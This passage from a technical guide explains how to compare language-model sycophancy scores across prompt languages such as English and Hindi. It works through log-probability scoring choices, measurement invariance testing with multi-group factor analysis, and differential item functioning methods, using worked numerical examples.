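Using totals instead of averages per token can reduce the effect of token counts when comparing languages, but it still favors shorter replies. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested several ways of measuring how well models predict text in different languages, using 50 small models trained on parallel text in ten languages. The average per token was strongly correlated with the number of tokens (−0.93), while the total for a passage showed no significant correlation with it (−0.19). However, the study compared translations of the same text, whereas a validating reply and a disagreeing one differ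 in meaning and often in length. If the Hindi translator needed more words to disagree politely, totals would make the model look more sycophantic in Hindi.

Dividing by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, removes the dependence on the tokenizer. *Apples to Apples?* warns against comparing such scores between languages, because some scripts need three bytes per character where English needs one. In a forced choice, both replies are normally in the same script, so this difference largely cancels out, although the relative length of the two replies still matters.

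The tester can avoid much of the problem by writing replies of similar length in every language. On an Italian benchmark, *Evalita-LLM* (2025) found no significant difference between raw and length-adjusted scores when the answer options had similar lengths.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes another option for multiple-choice tests, which is to subtract a reply's log-probability after a neutral prompt from its log-probability after the test prompt. For sycophancy, the neutral prompt could be the same question without the user's opinion. Suppose the validating reply's total is −12 after the user states the false claim and −15 after the neutral question, while the disagreeing reply's total is −15 after both. The user's opinion has then raised the validating reply's total by 3 and left the other unchanged. Each subtraction compares a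 reply with itself, so both totals cover the same number of tokens. The result measures how far the user's opinion moves the model, which is closer to sycophancy than a general preference for one reply, but it no longer shows which reply the model would give.

Since the probabilities are already available, calculating the results by total, by token and by byte takes very little extra computation. If the model looks more sycophantic in Hindi than in English under only one of these rules, the difference is more likely to come from the scoring than from the model.

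## Testing for a shared structure with multi-group factor analysis

Once every answer has a score, the tester can check whether the scores depend on sycophancy in the same way in both languages. For this kind of check, social scientists still mainly use multi-group confirmatory factor analysis (MGCFA), which the Swedish statistician Karl Jöreskog proposed in 1971. MGCFA is a statistical model used to test whether the same construct underlies the items in the same way in several groups.

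### The factor model

MGCFA represents the construct by a factor, a variable that affects the answers to several items. Each answer has three parts:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

The intercept is the expected answer when the construct is zero. The loading is how much the expected answer rises when the construct rises by one unit, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer. Each language has its own intercepts, loadings and error variances.

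Sycophancy has no natural scale, so the tester has to choose one. A common choice is to set the English group's mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

In an invented example, 100 language models take a four-item sycophancy scale in English and 100 similar models take it in Hindi. Separate groups keep the arithmetic simple, though the same models would normally take both versions, which requires a paired analysis. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic. The table shows the true values, which the tester doesn't know.

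| Item | Loading in both languages | English intercept | Hindi intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User insists on a false fact | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2. User presents a weak business plan | 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 3. User shares a bad poem | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 4. User disputes a correct answer | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Average | 0.75 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

On item 1, we would expect a language model one unit above average in sycophancy to score 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8 in either language. On item 2, we would expect the same model to score 3.3 in English and 4.1 in Hindi. The Hindi score may be higher because the translator made the user sound more attached to the plan.

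Suppose the two groups are equally sycophantic on average, with a mean of 0 on the construct. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) shows that the expected total score is the sum of the intercepts plus the construct's mean times the sum of the loadings. This gives 9.2 + 0 × 3.0 = 9.2 in English and 10.0 + 0 × 3.0 = 10.0 in Hindi. Dividing by four items gives scale means of 2.3 and 2.5, so the Hindi mean is 0.2 higher even though the groups are equally sycophantic.

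A real increase in sycophancy of about 0.27 units would also raise the scale mean by about 0.2 (0.27 × 0.75). But it would raise all four items in proportion to their loadings, by 0.21, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.24 points, whereas in the example item 2 rises by 0.8 and the others don't change. MGCFA can distinguish the two cases because it uses the pattern across items.

### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

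The tester fits a series of increasingly restrictive factor models and checks at each step whether the fit becomes much worse. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) traces the levels below to a 1993 paper by the psychometrician William Meredith.

| Level | What has to be the same in both languages | What the tester can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | No numbers |
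| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the construct is associated with other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the construct |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The same as for scalar |

Configural invariance would fail if the four items formed one factor in English but two in Hindi, for example one for facts (items 1 and 4) and one for feedback on the user's work (items 2 and 3). The two languages would then share no single tendency to compare. Testing configural invariance on a one-factor scale requires at least four items. With only three, the model estimates six parameters (three loadings and three error variances) from six variances and covariances, so it fits almost any data perfectly.

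Metric invariance would fail if politeness in Hindi required some praise for any poem. Every language model would then praise the bad poem, and item 3 would hardly distinguish sycophantic models from others. If metric invariance holds, the tester can check whether sycophancy falls by the same amount in both languages each time model size doubles, provided that size affects the items only through sycophancy. Metric invariance lets researchers compare covariances and unstandardized slopes. They often describe this as comparing correlations, but a correlation also depends on how much the respondents vary.

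The example passes the metric test but fails the scalar one because of item 2. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, which means that equally sycophantic respondents have the same expected answers in both groups. The groups' scores can still differ. If Hindi made models more sycophantic and each item had the same intercept in both groups, the averages would differ and comparing them would be valid.

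Meredith's full definition of invariance, which Sühr and colleagues use, requires respondents at the same level of the construct to have the same distribution of answers, not just the same average answer. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied researchers don't test for strict invariance, since it doesn't directly affect comparisons of averages.

Sočan demonstrates that even under scalar invariance, two respondents from different groups with the same total score can have different expected levels of the construct. This especially matters to a developer who wants to compare individual language models. A score contains error, so the best estimate of a respondent's true level lies somewhere between their own score and their group's average. Suppose models are on average half a unit more sycophantic in Hindi, and the factor explains 80% of the variance in total scores in both languages.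 If two models have the same total, the best estimate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 units higher for the one tested in Hindi. With a less reliable scale, where the factor explains 50%, the difference is 0.25 units.

### Measuring fit

The basic measure of fit is a chi-square statistic (χ²), which grows with the distance between the observed data and what the factor model implies. It also grows with the number of respondents, so in a very large sample trivial differences can lead researchers to reject a factor model. They therefore rely mostly on other measures calculated from χ².

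The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the factor model with a baseline in which the items are unrelated:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²_baseline − df_baseline)

Here df stands for degrees of freedom, the number of observed means, variances and covariances minus the number of values the factor model estimates. A CFI of 1 is the best possible. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. With *G* groups and *N* respondents in total, it is

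RMSEA = √[*G*(χ² − df) / (df × *N*)]

Both formulas replace a negative χ² − df with zero. By common rules of thumb, a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06 indicate a good fit, and many researchers accept 0.90 and 0.08.

The change in fit matters more when moving from one level to the next. Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold proposed in 2002 that invariance is doubtful if the CFI falls by more than 0.01. In 2007, Fang Fang Chen recommended using this limit together with a limit of 0.015 on the increase in RMSEA. Some researchers allow larger changes at the metric step. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), which compares many countries, uses limits of 0.02 for CFI and 0.03 for RMSEA for the metric step, but keeps Chen's limits for scalar invariance.

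The four-item example might produce these results, with a baseline χ² of 270 on 12 degrees of freedom:

| Factor model | χ² | df | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 5.0 | 4 | 0.996 | 0.050 |
| Metric | 8.2 | 7 | 0.995 | 0.041 |
| Scalar | 57.0 | 10 | 0.818 | 0.217 |
| Scalar, except for the intercept of item 2 | 10.3 | 9 | 0.995 | 0.038 |

Making the loadings equal hardly changes the fit, but making the intercepts equal lowers the CFI by 0.177, far beyond the limit. The tester should therefore not yet compare averages.

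Real results are often less clear. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) tested English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire on which people rate how empathic a technology seems. The CFI was 0.974 for the configural model, 0.971 for the metric model and 0.964 for the scalar model, so each drop was within the limit of 0.01. The RMSEA was 0.082, 0.081 and 0.086 for the same models. These changes support comparing averages between the two versions, although the RMSEA was already slightly too high for the configural model. A tester would want roughly this analysis for a translated sycophancy scale.

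These limits are conventions, and using several at once is not necessarily safer. *PREVis* (2024), which developed a scale for the readability of charts, cites a warning that one popular combination of limits tends to reject factor models that fit well. It also notes that a confirmatory analysis should be expected to look good when run on the same data used to find the factors. A tester who uses 100 language models to find which items belong together should therefore confirm the structure on different language models.

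### Partial invariance

When scalar invariance fails, the tester can look for the items responsible. In the example, there is a gap of 0.8 points between the languages on item 2 and no gap on the other items. The scalar model estimates that sycophancy is about 0.24 units higher in Hindi, which predicts too small a gap on item 2 and too large a gap on the rest. Statistical software reports how much the fit would improve if each restriction were lifted, and the improvement would be largest for item 2.

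The tester then lets item 2 have a different intercept in each language and keeps the other three intercepts equal, which is called partial invariance. Those three items have the same averages in both languages, so the estimated difference in sycophancy falls to zero. The estimated intercept of item 2 is 2.6 in English and 3.4 in Hindi. The raw scale means are still 2.3 in English and 2.5 in Hindi, so the tester has to report the estimated levels of sycophancy instead.

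Leitgöb and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that two items with equal loadings and intercepts across groups may be enough to compare averages. Some studies have found that partial invariance is not sufficient, but a detailed 2019 simulation found that it is sufficient under various conditions.

One of these conditions is that the tester has freed the right items, and the data alone can't establish that. The table shows three ways to divide the same observed averages between a difference in sycophancy and differences in the intercepts.

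| Assumed difference in sycophancy (Hindi − English) | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.24 | −0.19 | +0.63 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| 1.14 | −0.91 | 0 | −0.69 | −1.03 |

All three rows reproduce the observed averages exactly. In the last row, item 2 is unbiased, models are much more sycophantic in Hindi, and the translation hides this on the other three items. A tester using partial invariance would choose the first row because it needs only one biased item. That choice is reasonable if translation errors are isolated, but it would mislead the tester if most or all of the items shared a bias.

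Freeing an intercept also removes the item from the comparison of averages, which discards a real finding if language models do flatter business plans more in Hindi. The tester should therefore check whether the wording of item 2 makes the Hindi user sound more attached to the plan and, if so, correct or decenter the item and run it again. If the gap remains, the tester should report it as a difference in how models respond to business plans.

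### The alignment method

Freeing intercepts one at a time is manageable with two languages and four items. With 20 items in 25 languages, there are 500 intercepts and 500 loadings, and the order in which the tester frees them can affect the result. Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced the alignment method in 2014 for comparisons with many groups.

Alignment starts from the configural model, in which every language has its own loadings and intercepts. It then searches for the averages and variances of the construct that minimize the total difference between the languages' loadings and intercepts. The usual rule is roughly to add up the square roots of the differences, which favors a few large differences over many small ones. The first row of the table above would score √0.80 = 0.89, the second 2.08 and the third 2.80. Alignment would therefore choose the first row, as partial invariance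 did, without the tester having to pick an item.

The method assumes that most of the loadings and intercepts are about equal across groups. Bratt (2025) reports in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* that Asparouhov and Muthén first suggested comparisons would usually be valid if no more than 20% of these parameters differed between groups, and later that higher percentages could be acceptable.

If many small differences cancel each other out, a Bayesian method may be more suitable. The tester specifies in advance that the difference between two intercepts is probably close to zero, for example with a variance of 0.01, rather than requiring them to be equal. Leitgöb and colleagues advise caution when the differences are large or systematic, because this method pulls a strongly biased item toward the average and distorts the sound ones. It would therefore be a poor choice for the four-item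 example.

### Yes/no and ordered answers

The basic factor model treats answers as continuous numbers, but many sycophancy tests only record whether a model agreed. For such items, researchers assume that each respondent has an underlying inclination to agree, which depends on the construct and on error as in the basic model. The respondent agrees if this inclination exceeds a threshold. An item with five ordered answers has four thresholds. The thresholds play the role of the intercepts when comparing averages, so they have to be equal in both languages.

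Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold for a false claim is 0.52 in English. A respondent with a construct level of zero will agree 30% of the time. If a leading question lowers the threshold to 0.13 in Hindi, the same respondent will agree 45% of the time. With yes/no items, testers often go straight from the configural to the scalar model, because a single threshold gives too little information to test the loadings separately.

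Treating yes/no answers as continuous can make a sound item look biased. Suppose the underlying inclinations on two items have a correlation of 0.5 in both languages. If respondents answer yes half the time in Hindi, the correlation between their yes/no answers will be 0.33. If they answer yes only 5% of the time in English, it will be 0.20. An ordinary factor analysis would find weaker loadings in English, but one with thresholds could recover the 0.5 in both languages. Sycophancy tests can realistically face this problem because some models, like those in Sattigeri's study, rarely give sycophantic answers in English. If an item never draws a sycophantic answer, no statistical method can estimate its loading.

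### Do comparisons need invariance?

Some social scientists think invariance testing has become too strict. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that much of the apparent failure of invariance between countries is an arithmetic effect of using scales with fixed endpoints. When a country's average is near one end of the scale, its answers have less room to vary and the items correlate differently, even if people everywhere understand them the same way. They also report that failing the test does not affect how well a measure relates to other variables across countries, and they consider those relationships better evidence of validity than invariance.

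Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered answers already deal with the problem of endpoints. They also object that checking a measure against other variables only works if those variables are comparable between countries. Their two examples show that ignoring violations of invariance can substantially distort conclusions. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, respond with a mathematical proof that differences between group averages on closed scales produce failures of invariance.

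They also disagree about what a scale is. MGCFA assumes that a construct causes the answers, so the items should correlate. Welzel and colleagues think of a scale as a sum of parts that don't have to correlate. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, which researchers can measure by adding up units of different drinks even if beer drinkers don't drink wine. Some sycophancy scores are of this kind. If a developer takes a random sample of user messages and counts how often the model gives in, the result describes the model's behavior on those messages whether or not the items share a factor. The developer doesn't need MGCFA, but still has to make sure the messages and the scoring are comparable between the two languages.

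Other critics accept the statistics but object to making them a requirement for comparing groups. Bratt quotes David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner, who complain about the "prohibitionist tone" of the discussion and worry that it puts researchers who collect data in several countries at a disadvantage compared with those who never leave their home campus. Something similar could happen in AI testing if a developer who published an imperfect Hindi comparison got more criticism than one who tested only in English. Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke go further. According to Logvinenko's *Testing the Tests* (2024), they hold that a statistical failure of invariance usually doesn't threaten the validity of comparisons between groups, and that researchers should use invariance tests to explore their data. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that invariance testing arose from a concern for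 fairness in selecting individuals, such as students and employees, and is rarely appropriate for comparing societies.

Bratt tested whether the dispute matters in practice, using answers about trust from 546,954 people in 39 European countries. The data did not meet Chen's limits for scalar invariance, but the countries' simple averages correlated between 0.983 and 0.999 with scores from the alignment method. The simple averages ranked countries nearly as well as those scores did, although their margins of error were too narrow.

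Despite this result, a biased item can still matter when a tester compares two languages. A correlation across 39 countries can be high because the countries differ so much in trust that a small bias in each average has little effect. Bratt notes that a correlation of 0.98 can hide a substantial discrepancy for one or two countries. In the four-item example, a bias of only 0.2 points accounts for the whole difference between English and Hindi.

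The critics make a stronger case when they say that passing the test is not enough. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one round of Bratt's survey replaced interviews with self-completed questionnaires, which probably changed how people answered. Bratt used this known difference to check what an invariance test can detect, and concluded that invariance does not guarantee equivalent measurement. Testers should therefore inspect the items after a failed test, and treat a pass as one piece of evidence that the scores are comparable.

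The items that fail may also vary from one sample to the next. When Bratt repeated the alignment analysis for 12 countries in each round of the survey, some items failed consistently, as one about fairness did in France, but many others failed only in some rounds. Before concluding that a translated item is biased, a tester should check whether it fails again with a new set of language models.

### What researchers have done with language models

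No published study appears to have used multi-group confirmatory factor analysis to compare a dispositional test of language models across prompt languages. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) compared the political scores of five models in English, Spanish and French, but state that they did not run a full latent-variable test of invariance. Five models are far too few respondents for a factor analysis. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė planned to apply Cheung and Rensvold's criterion in their Lithuanian audit, but ran into convergence problems.

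Psychologists often skip the test as well. Logvinenko describes a review of 929 comparisons between groups or points in time, drawn from 96 articles in two journals. Only 4% of the measures had invariance test results available. When the reviewers ran the tests on the published data, 58% failed at the configural level.

The closest example with language models compares genders. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) had a language model simulate men and women answering a questionnaire. The CFI was 0.954 for the configural model, 0.953 for the metric and 0.932 for the scalar. The last drop, 0.021, exceeds the limit of 0.01, so comparing the simulated men's and women's averages would be doubtful. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that such analyses reveal little about how well a model can simulate people. That objection doesn't apply to a tester who wants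 to know whether two translations work alike.

A difference in scores between languages doesn't by itself show that measurement invariance has failed, but other studies draw conclusions about invariance from such differences. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) reports each language's score as a percentage deviation from the English score. Extraversion, for example, averaged 8.2% higher in Russian. Contreras cites deviations of 5–20% between translated versions of the same item as violations of measurement invariance.

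Similar rankings across languages don't show invariance, either. Didenko and colleagues gave 11 models their test of cultural values in English and Russian, and report that the order of the models was stable across languages and other changes even when scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. If every Russian intercept were higher by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but comparing the languages' averages would be wrong.

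A 2026 dissertation, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, applied the idea of invariance to prompt formats. It treated 6,005 combinations of features such as the order of the answer options as separate groups, and analyzed how five models performed on tasks in each. It measured ability rather than tendencies, but it identified a difficulty that also applies to prompt languages. Psychologists usually assume that a person's group affects how an item works, and that the test doesn't change the person. But changing a prompt can alter both the task's difficulty and the model's ability. Similarly, switching to Hindi can change the item and also make the model more deferential.

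Testers with few language models could start with a simpler method, the multiple indicators multiple causes (MIMIC) model, which needs fewer respondents than MGCFA. It analyzes both languages together and estimates the effect of language on the construct and any direct effect on individual items. In the four-item example, Hindi would have no effect on sycophancy and a direct effect of 0.8 on item 2. The standard version assumes that the loadings are equal in both languages, so it can't detect an item that distinguishes sycophantic models well in English but poorly in Hindi.

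## Finding individual items that behave differently after translation

Factor analysis examines all the items together, but a tester can also check each one for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when respondents who are equal on the construct answer an item differently in two languages. Most DIF methods come from educational testing, where examiners use them to check whether a question is unfair to one group of students. In a sycophancy test, the sycophantic answer takes the place of the correct one, so an "easy" item is one that models readily answer sycophantically.

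### Matching respondents first

A raw difference between languages on an item isn't evidence of differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose 100 models take a test in English and 100 others take it in Hindi. In both languages, 20% of the models with low total scores and 60% of those with high total scores give the sycophantic answer to one item. If 80 of the English group but only 20 of the Hindi group have low totals, the item's overall rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28% in English and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 52% in Hindi. The item works identically in the two languages, and the 24-point gap exists only because the Hindi group is more sycophantic. Psychometricians call this kind of group difference impact. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews the methods for separating it from DIF.

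All of these methods compare respondents at the same level of the construct. Nobody can observe that level directly, so the simplest methods estimate it from the total score, with or without the item under study. Either estimate can be misleading if many of the other items are biased.

When the same models take both versions, a model might score 6 in English and 9 in Hindi. The tester then compares the model's English answers with the Hindi answers of models that scored 6 in Hindi, and its Hindi answers with the English answers of models that scored 9 in English. Because of this matching, DIF methods can only find items that stand out from the rest. A general rise in sycophancy in Hindi doesn't count as DIF, and neither does a translation fault that affects every item equally.

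### The Mantel-Haenszel method

The Mantel-Haenszel method divides respondents into groups with similar total scores and compares answers across languages within each group. In an invented example, 100 models answer one item in each language.

| Total score | Version | Sycophantic | Not sycophantic | Odds of a sycophantic answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | English | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Low | Hindi | 20 | 30 | 0.67 |
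| High | English | 30 | 20 | 1.50 |
| High | Hindi | 40 | 10 | 4.00 |

For each score group, let *A* and *B* be the numbers of sycophantic and other answers in English, *C* and *D* the same numbers in Hindi, and *T* the total. The common odds ratio is

*α* = Σ(*A* × *D* / *T*) / Σ(*B* × *C* / *T*)

In the low group, *A* × *D* / *T* is 10 × 30 / 100 = 3 and *B* × *C* / *T* is 40 × 20 / 100 = 8. The high group gives the same two numbers, so *α* = (3 + 3) / (8 + 8) = 0.375. At the same total score, the odds of a sycophantic answer in English are 0.375 times the odds in Hindi.

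The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, multiplies the natural logarithm of this ratio by −2.35 to convert it to the ETS "delta" scale. Here, this gives −2.35 × ln(0.375) = 2.3. A positive value means that the item draws more sycophantic answers in Hindi. Without the multiplication, the logarithm is in units called logits, and the difference is 0.98 logits.

ETS sorts items into three categories, which *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!* gives in logits:

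| Category | Size of the difference | Statistical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A (negligible) | Any item that doesn't qualify for B or C | None |
| B (slight to moderate) | At least 0.43 logits (1 delta unit) | Significantly different from zero |
| C (moderate to large) | At least 0.64 logits (1.5 delta units) | Significantly greater than 0.43 logits |

The example is well above the minimum size for C, but it barely meets the statistical requirement. Its standard error is about 0.32 logits, so it exceeds 0.43 by 1.7 standard errors. If the true difference were 0.43 logits, an excess at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A common shortcut requires two standard errors and would put the item in category B. Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that the rule for C often fails to detect DIF even in large samples.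 A tester with only 100 models should therefore inspect the items in B as well.

Two score groups are also rather few. A 20-item test has 21 possible totals, but 100 models per language would average only about five at each total, so the tester has to combine some totals into wider groups. If a group is too wide, the Hindi respondents in it may still be more sycophantic than the English ones, and some impact will look like DIF.

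The standard test also assumes that the 200 answers come from 200 unrelated respondents. If the same 100 models took both versions, their answers are paired, so the test overstates the standard error and may miss real DIF.

Counting repeated runs of one model as separate respondents can cause the opposite error. *Multilevel Generalized Mantel-Haenszel for Differential Item Functioning Detection* describes the same problem in schools, where the usual tests can produce too many false positives because students in the same classroom resemble one another. Resampling whole models, while keeping all of each model's answers in both languages together, addresses both errors.

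### Logistic regression and non-uniform DIF

In the example, Hindi raises the odds of a sycophantic answer by the same factor in both score groups, which is called uniform DIF. In non-uniform DIF, the effect of language depends on the respondent's level of the trait. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) notes that the Mantel-Haenszel method was not designed to detect non-uniform DIF.

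To see why, suppose the high scorers had given 40 sycophantic answers in English and 30 in Hindi, instead of the other way round. The common odds ratio would be (3 + 8) / (8 + 3) = 1, which indicates no DIF. But in English, 20% of low scorers and 80% of high scorers would give the sycophantic answer, compared with 40% and 60% in Hindi, so the Hindi item would be much worse at distinguishing sycophantic models from others.

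Logistic regression can detect both kinds. If *P* is the probability of a sycophantic answer, the model is

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*S* + *β*₂*G* + *β*₃(*S* × *G*)

where *S* is the score used for matching and *G* is 0 for English and 1 for Hindi. If *β*₃ is zero, then *β*₂ measures uniform DIF. A *β*₃ other than zero indicates non-uniform DIF. With *S* set to 0 for low scorers and 1 for high scorers, the original example gives *β*₂ = 0.98 and *β*₃ = 0. The altered one gives *β*₂ = 0.98 and *β*₃ = −1.96, so the effect of Hindi is +0.98 logits for low scorers and −0.98 for high scorers.

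A tester can also enter the score as a number from 0 to 20 instead of dividing respondents into wide groups. *A Handbook on the Theory and Methods of Differential Item Functioning (DIF)* (Zumbo, 1999) applies the same approach to ordered answers, so the tester could use it when a judge rates replies from 1 to 5.

### Comparing item parameters

Item response theory (IRT) replaces the total score with an estimate of the construct itself. In a common version, the probability that a respondent at level *θ* gives the sycophantic answer is

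*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The difficulty *b* is the level at which this probability is 50%. The discrimination *a* measures how sharply the probability rises around that level and is much like a loading in factor analysis. The Rasch model is a simpler version in which every item has the same discrimination. A difference in *b* between languages is uniform DIF, and a difference in *a* is non-uniform DIF.

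The tester can't directly compare difficulties from separate analyses of the English and Hindi answers, because each analysis usually sets its own average respondent to zero. If models are one unit more sycophantic in Hindi, every Hindi difficulty will come out one unit lower even though no item has changed.

Anchor items, which the tester assumes work alike in both languages, solve this problem. The average shift in their difficulties shows how far apart the two scales are. Suppose the anchors' difficulties are on average 0.5 units lower in Hindi than in English, and another item has a difficulty of 0.4 in English and −1.1 in Hindi. Its raw shift is −1.5, and subtracting the anchors' shift of −0.5 gives an estimated DIF of −1.0. The tester then divides this estimate by its standard error to see whether it could be due to chance.

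### Choosing the anchors

The result depends heavily on which items are used as anchors. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five items whose true differences between two groups are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits. The table applies their numbers to a sycophancy test.

| Anchor | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Estimated sycophancy in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of items 1–3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | Correct |
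| Item 5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 too high |

A tester who chose item 5 would conclude that the three sound items were biased, that item 5 was fine, and that models were considerably more sycophantic in Hindi than they really are. Both rows predict identical answers, so collecting more data would not reveal the mistake. Partial invariance in factor analysis has the same weakness.

This makes choosing anchors circular, because the tester needs unbiased items to find out which items are biased. A common approach, called purification or refinement, starts with all the items as anchors, removes those that show DIF and repeats the analysis until the set stops changing. But each set of anchors determines which items look biased and are therefore left out of the next set. Wallin and Huang point out that the final anchors may still be biased. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing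 Anchoring Items* (2021) adds that the outcome can depend on the starting set, and that later significance tests may produce more false positives than their stated rate.

Purification is still often worth doing. Zwick found that it improves detection when most of the DIF goes in one direction, but can worsen it when the DIF is balanced. She recommends purification if the tester knows nothing about the likely pattern.

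Another approach is to choose the scale on which total DIF is smallest. In the Rasch model, this sets the median item's DIF to zero. It works for the five items above, since their median is 0. But if item 3 had a true difference of 0.5, the median would be 0.5, and the two remaining unbiased items would appear biased by −0.5. The method therefore fails if most items are biased in the same direction. That could easily happen in a Hindi sycophancy test if the translator made nearly every user more polite.

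Testers can reduce the circularity by using evidence other than the scores. Before running any models, they could ask bilingual reviewers to pick anchor items in which the user sounds equally certain and polite in both languages and the claim is equally easy to check. They can then repeat the analysis with a different set of anchors. If an item shows DIF with only one of the sets, they shouldn't draw a firm conclusion about it. They can be more confident about differences between pairs of items. For example, item 5 is 0.2 logits above item 4 in both rows of the table, although this alone doesn't show which of the two items changed.

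Tests of people can avoid anchors by using randomly formed groups of bilingual respondents, because the groups are equal on average and the two scales therefore already match. Sireci and Berberoglu (2000), in *Using bilingual respondents to evaluate translated-adapted items*, gave such groups English and Turkish versions of a course evaluation form and report that the method was effective for flagging items. As with Brislin's bilingual students, the method doesn't transfer to a sycophancy test, because the model's tendency may itself change with the language.

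### DIF in translated maths and knowledge tests

Dhar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how translated items behave with language models. They gave 102 models 250 maths problems, each in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 multiple-choice questions, each in seven languages, on subjects such as medicine, business and the humanities. All the models were open-weight and had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The researchers then fitted IRT models separately for each language, using 568,900 answers.

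They first checked whether the items kept the same order of difficulty across languages. Kendall's *W* measures agreement among several rankings and equals 1 if they are identical. With the Rasch model, *W* was 0.54 for the maths problems and between 0.51 and 0.66 for the six subject areas of the knowledge test. *W* is easier to interpret when converted to the average rank correlation between two languages, which is (*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1) for *m* languages, or about 0.50 for maths. Correlations for individual pairs ranged from 0.72 for German and Russian to 0.19 for French and Telugu.

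The rankings of items by discrimination agreed much less. In the two-parameter IRT model, *W* was 0.19 for maths and between 0.13 and 0.32 for the knowledge test. By the same formula, 0.19 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.10. The lowest value on the knowledge test is no better than chance, since *W* averages 1/7, or 0.14, for seven unrelated rankings.

Poor estimates don't explain this. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and estimated the maths items' discrimination separately in each, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.61 within a language. An item that separates strong models from weak ones in English therefore does so fairly consistently, but we can't expect it to do the same in Telugu.

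The differential item functioning (DIF) analysis used the Rasch model to compare each language with English. The anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages, and the rest were tested for DIF.

| Test | Average share of tested items with DIF | Range across languages | Average size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 48.3% | 34–63% (highest in Swahili and Telugu) | 1.14 logits |
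| General knowledge | 31.8% | 21% (Spanish) to 69% (Swahili) | 1.50 logits |

Both average shifts are far above the 0.64 logits that ETS requires for its largest category. For a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly, the average shift among items with DIF would change that chance by roughly 38 percentage points. However, the averages are somewhat inflated because they include only the size of each shift, not its direction, so chance errors don't cancel out.

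The percentages also leave out the anchors. The researchers tested 187 of the 250 maths items, so if none of the 63 anchors had DIF, about 36% of the whole test had DIF in an average language. We don't know that the anchors were free of DIF, because the researchers chose them using the same answers. A very easy item may also keep a stable rank because nearly every model gets it right in every language, and such an item gives little information about how far apart the two scales are.

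The standard errors are another weakness. Because the researchers fitted each language separately, they probably don't account for the same models answering in both languages. As in the Mantel-Haenszel example, this could make the test miss some DIF. Many open-weight models are also closely related, which could instead make the test flag DIF that isn't there.

The results for science conflict. Difficulty rankings agreed better across languages in science and medicine than in the other subjects (an average *W* of 0.65 compared with 0.56), and Dhar and colleagues conclude that scientific and technical items are more stable under translation. But science and technology also had the highest rate of DIF, at 45.1%, while the humanities had the lowest, at 23.5%. The rankings alone therefore don't show that items about facts will behave the same way after translation.

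The study also checked whether a shorter test could replace the full one. Choosing half of the knowledge questions by their difficulty in one language gave a ranking of new models that correlated 0.88 with their ranking on the full test in another language. Choosing by both difficulty and discrimination lowered the correlation to 0.78. Shortening a sycophancy test to the items that best separate models in English may therefore give a poor selection for Hindi.

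These percentages come from capability tests and should not be used as estimates for dispositional ones. DIF could be more common in sycophancy items, because they depend on details such as how polite the user is, whereas a maths problem has the same correct answer in every language and politeness hardly affects its difficulty. DIF could also be less common, because a model doesn't need to solve a hard problem in Swahili to notice that a user wants agreement. The methods may also work less well. If politeness pushes most sycophancy items in the same direction, items with stable ranks can all share that bias and will make bad anchors. And if models rarely give sycophantic answers in English, the difficulty estimates in English will be very uncertain.

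Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the items that shift. They did not examine the wording of those items, so we don't know how many shifts come from translation errors and how many from gaps in what models know in a particular language.

### Treating prompt variants as groups

A comparison of English and Hindi has two groups. If a tester also varies the form of address, the order of the options and the wording of the instructions, each combination becomes a separate group. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, the dissertation that analysed 6,005 prompt formats, offers methods for handling this many groups.

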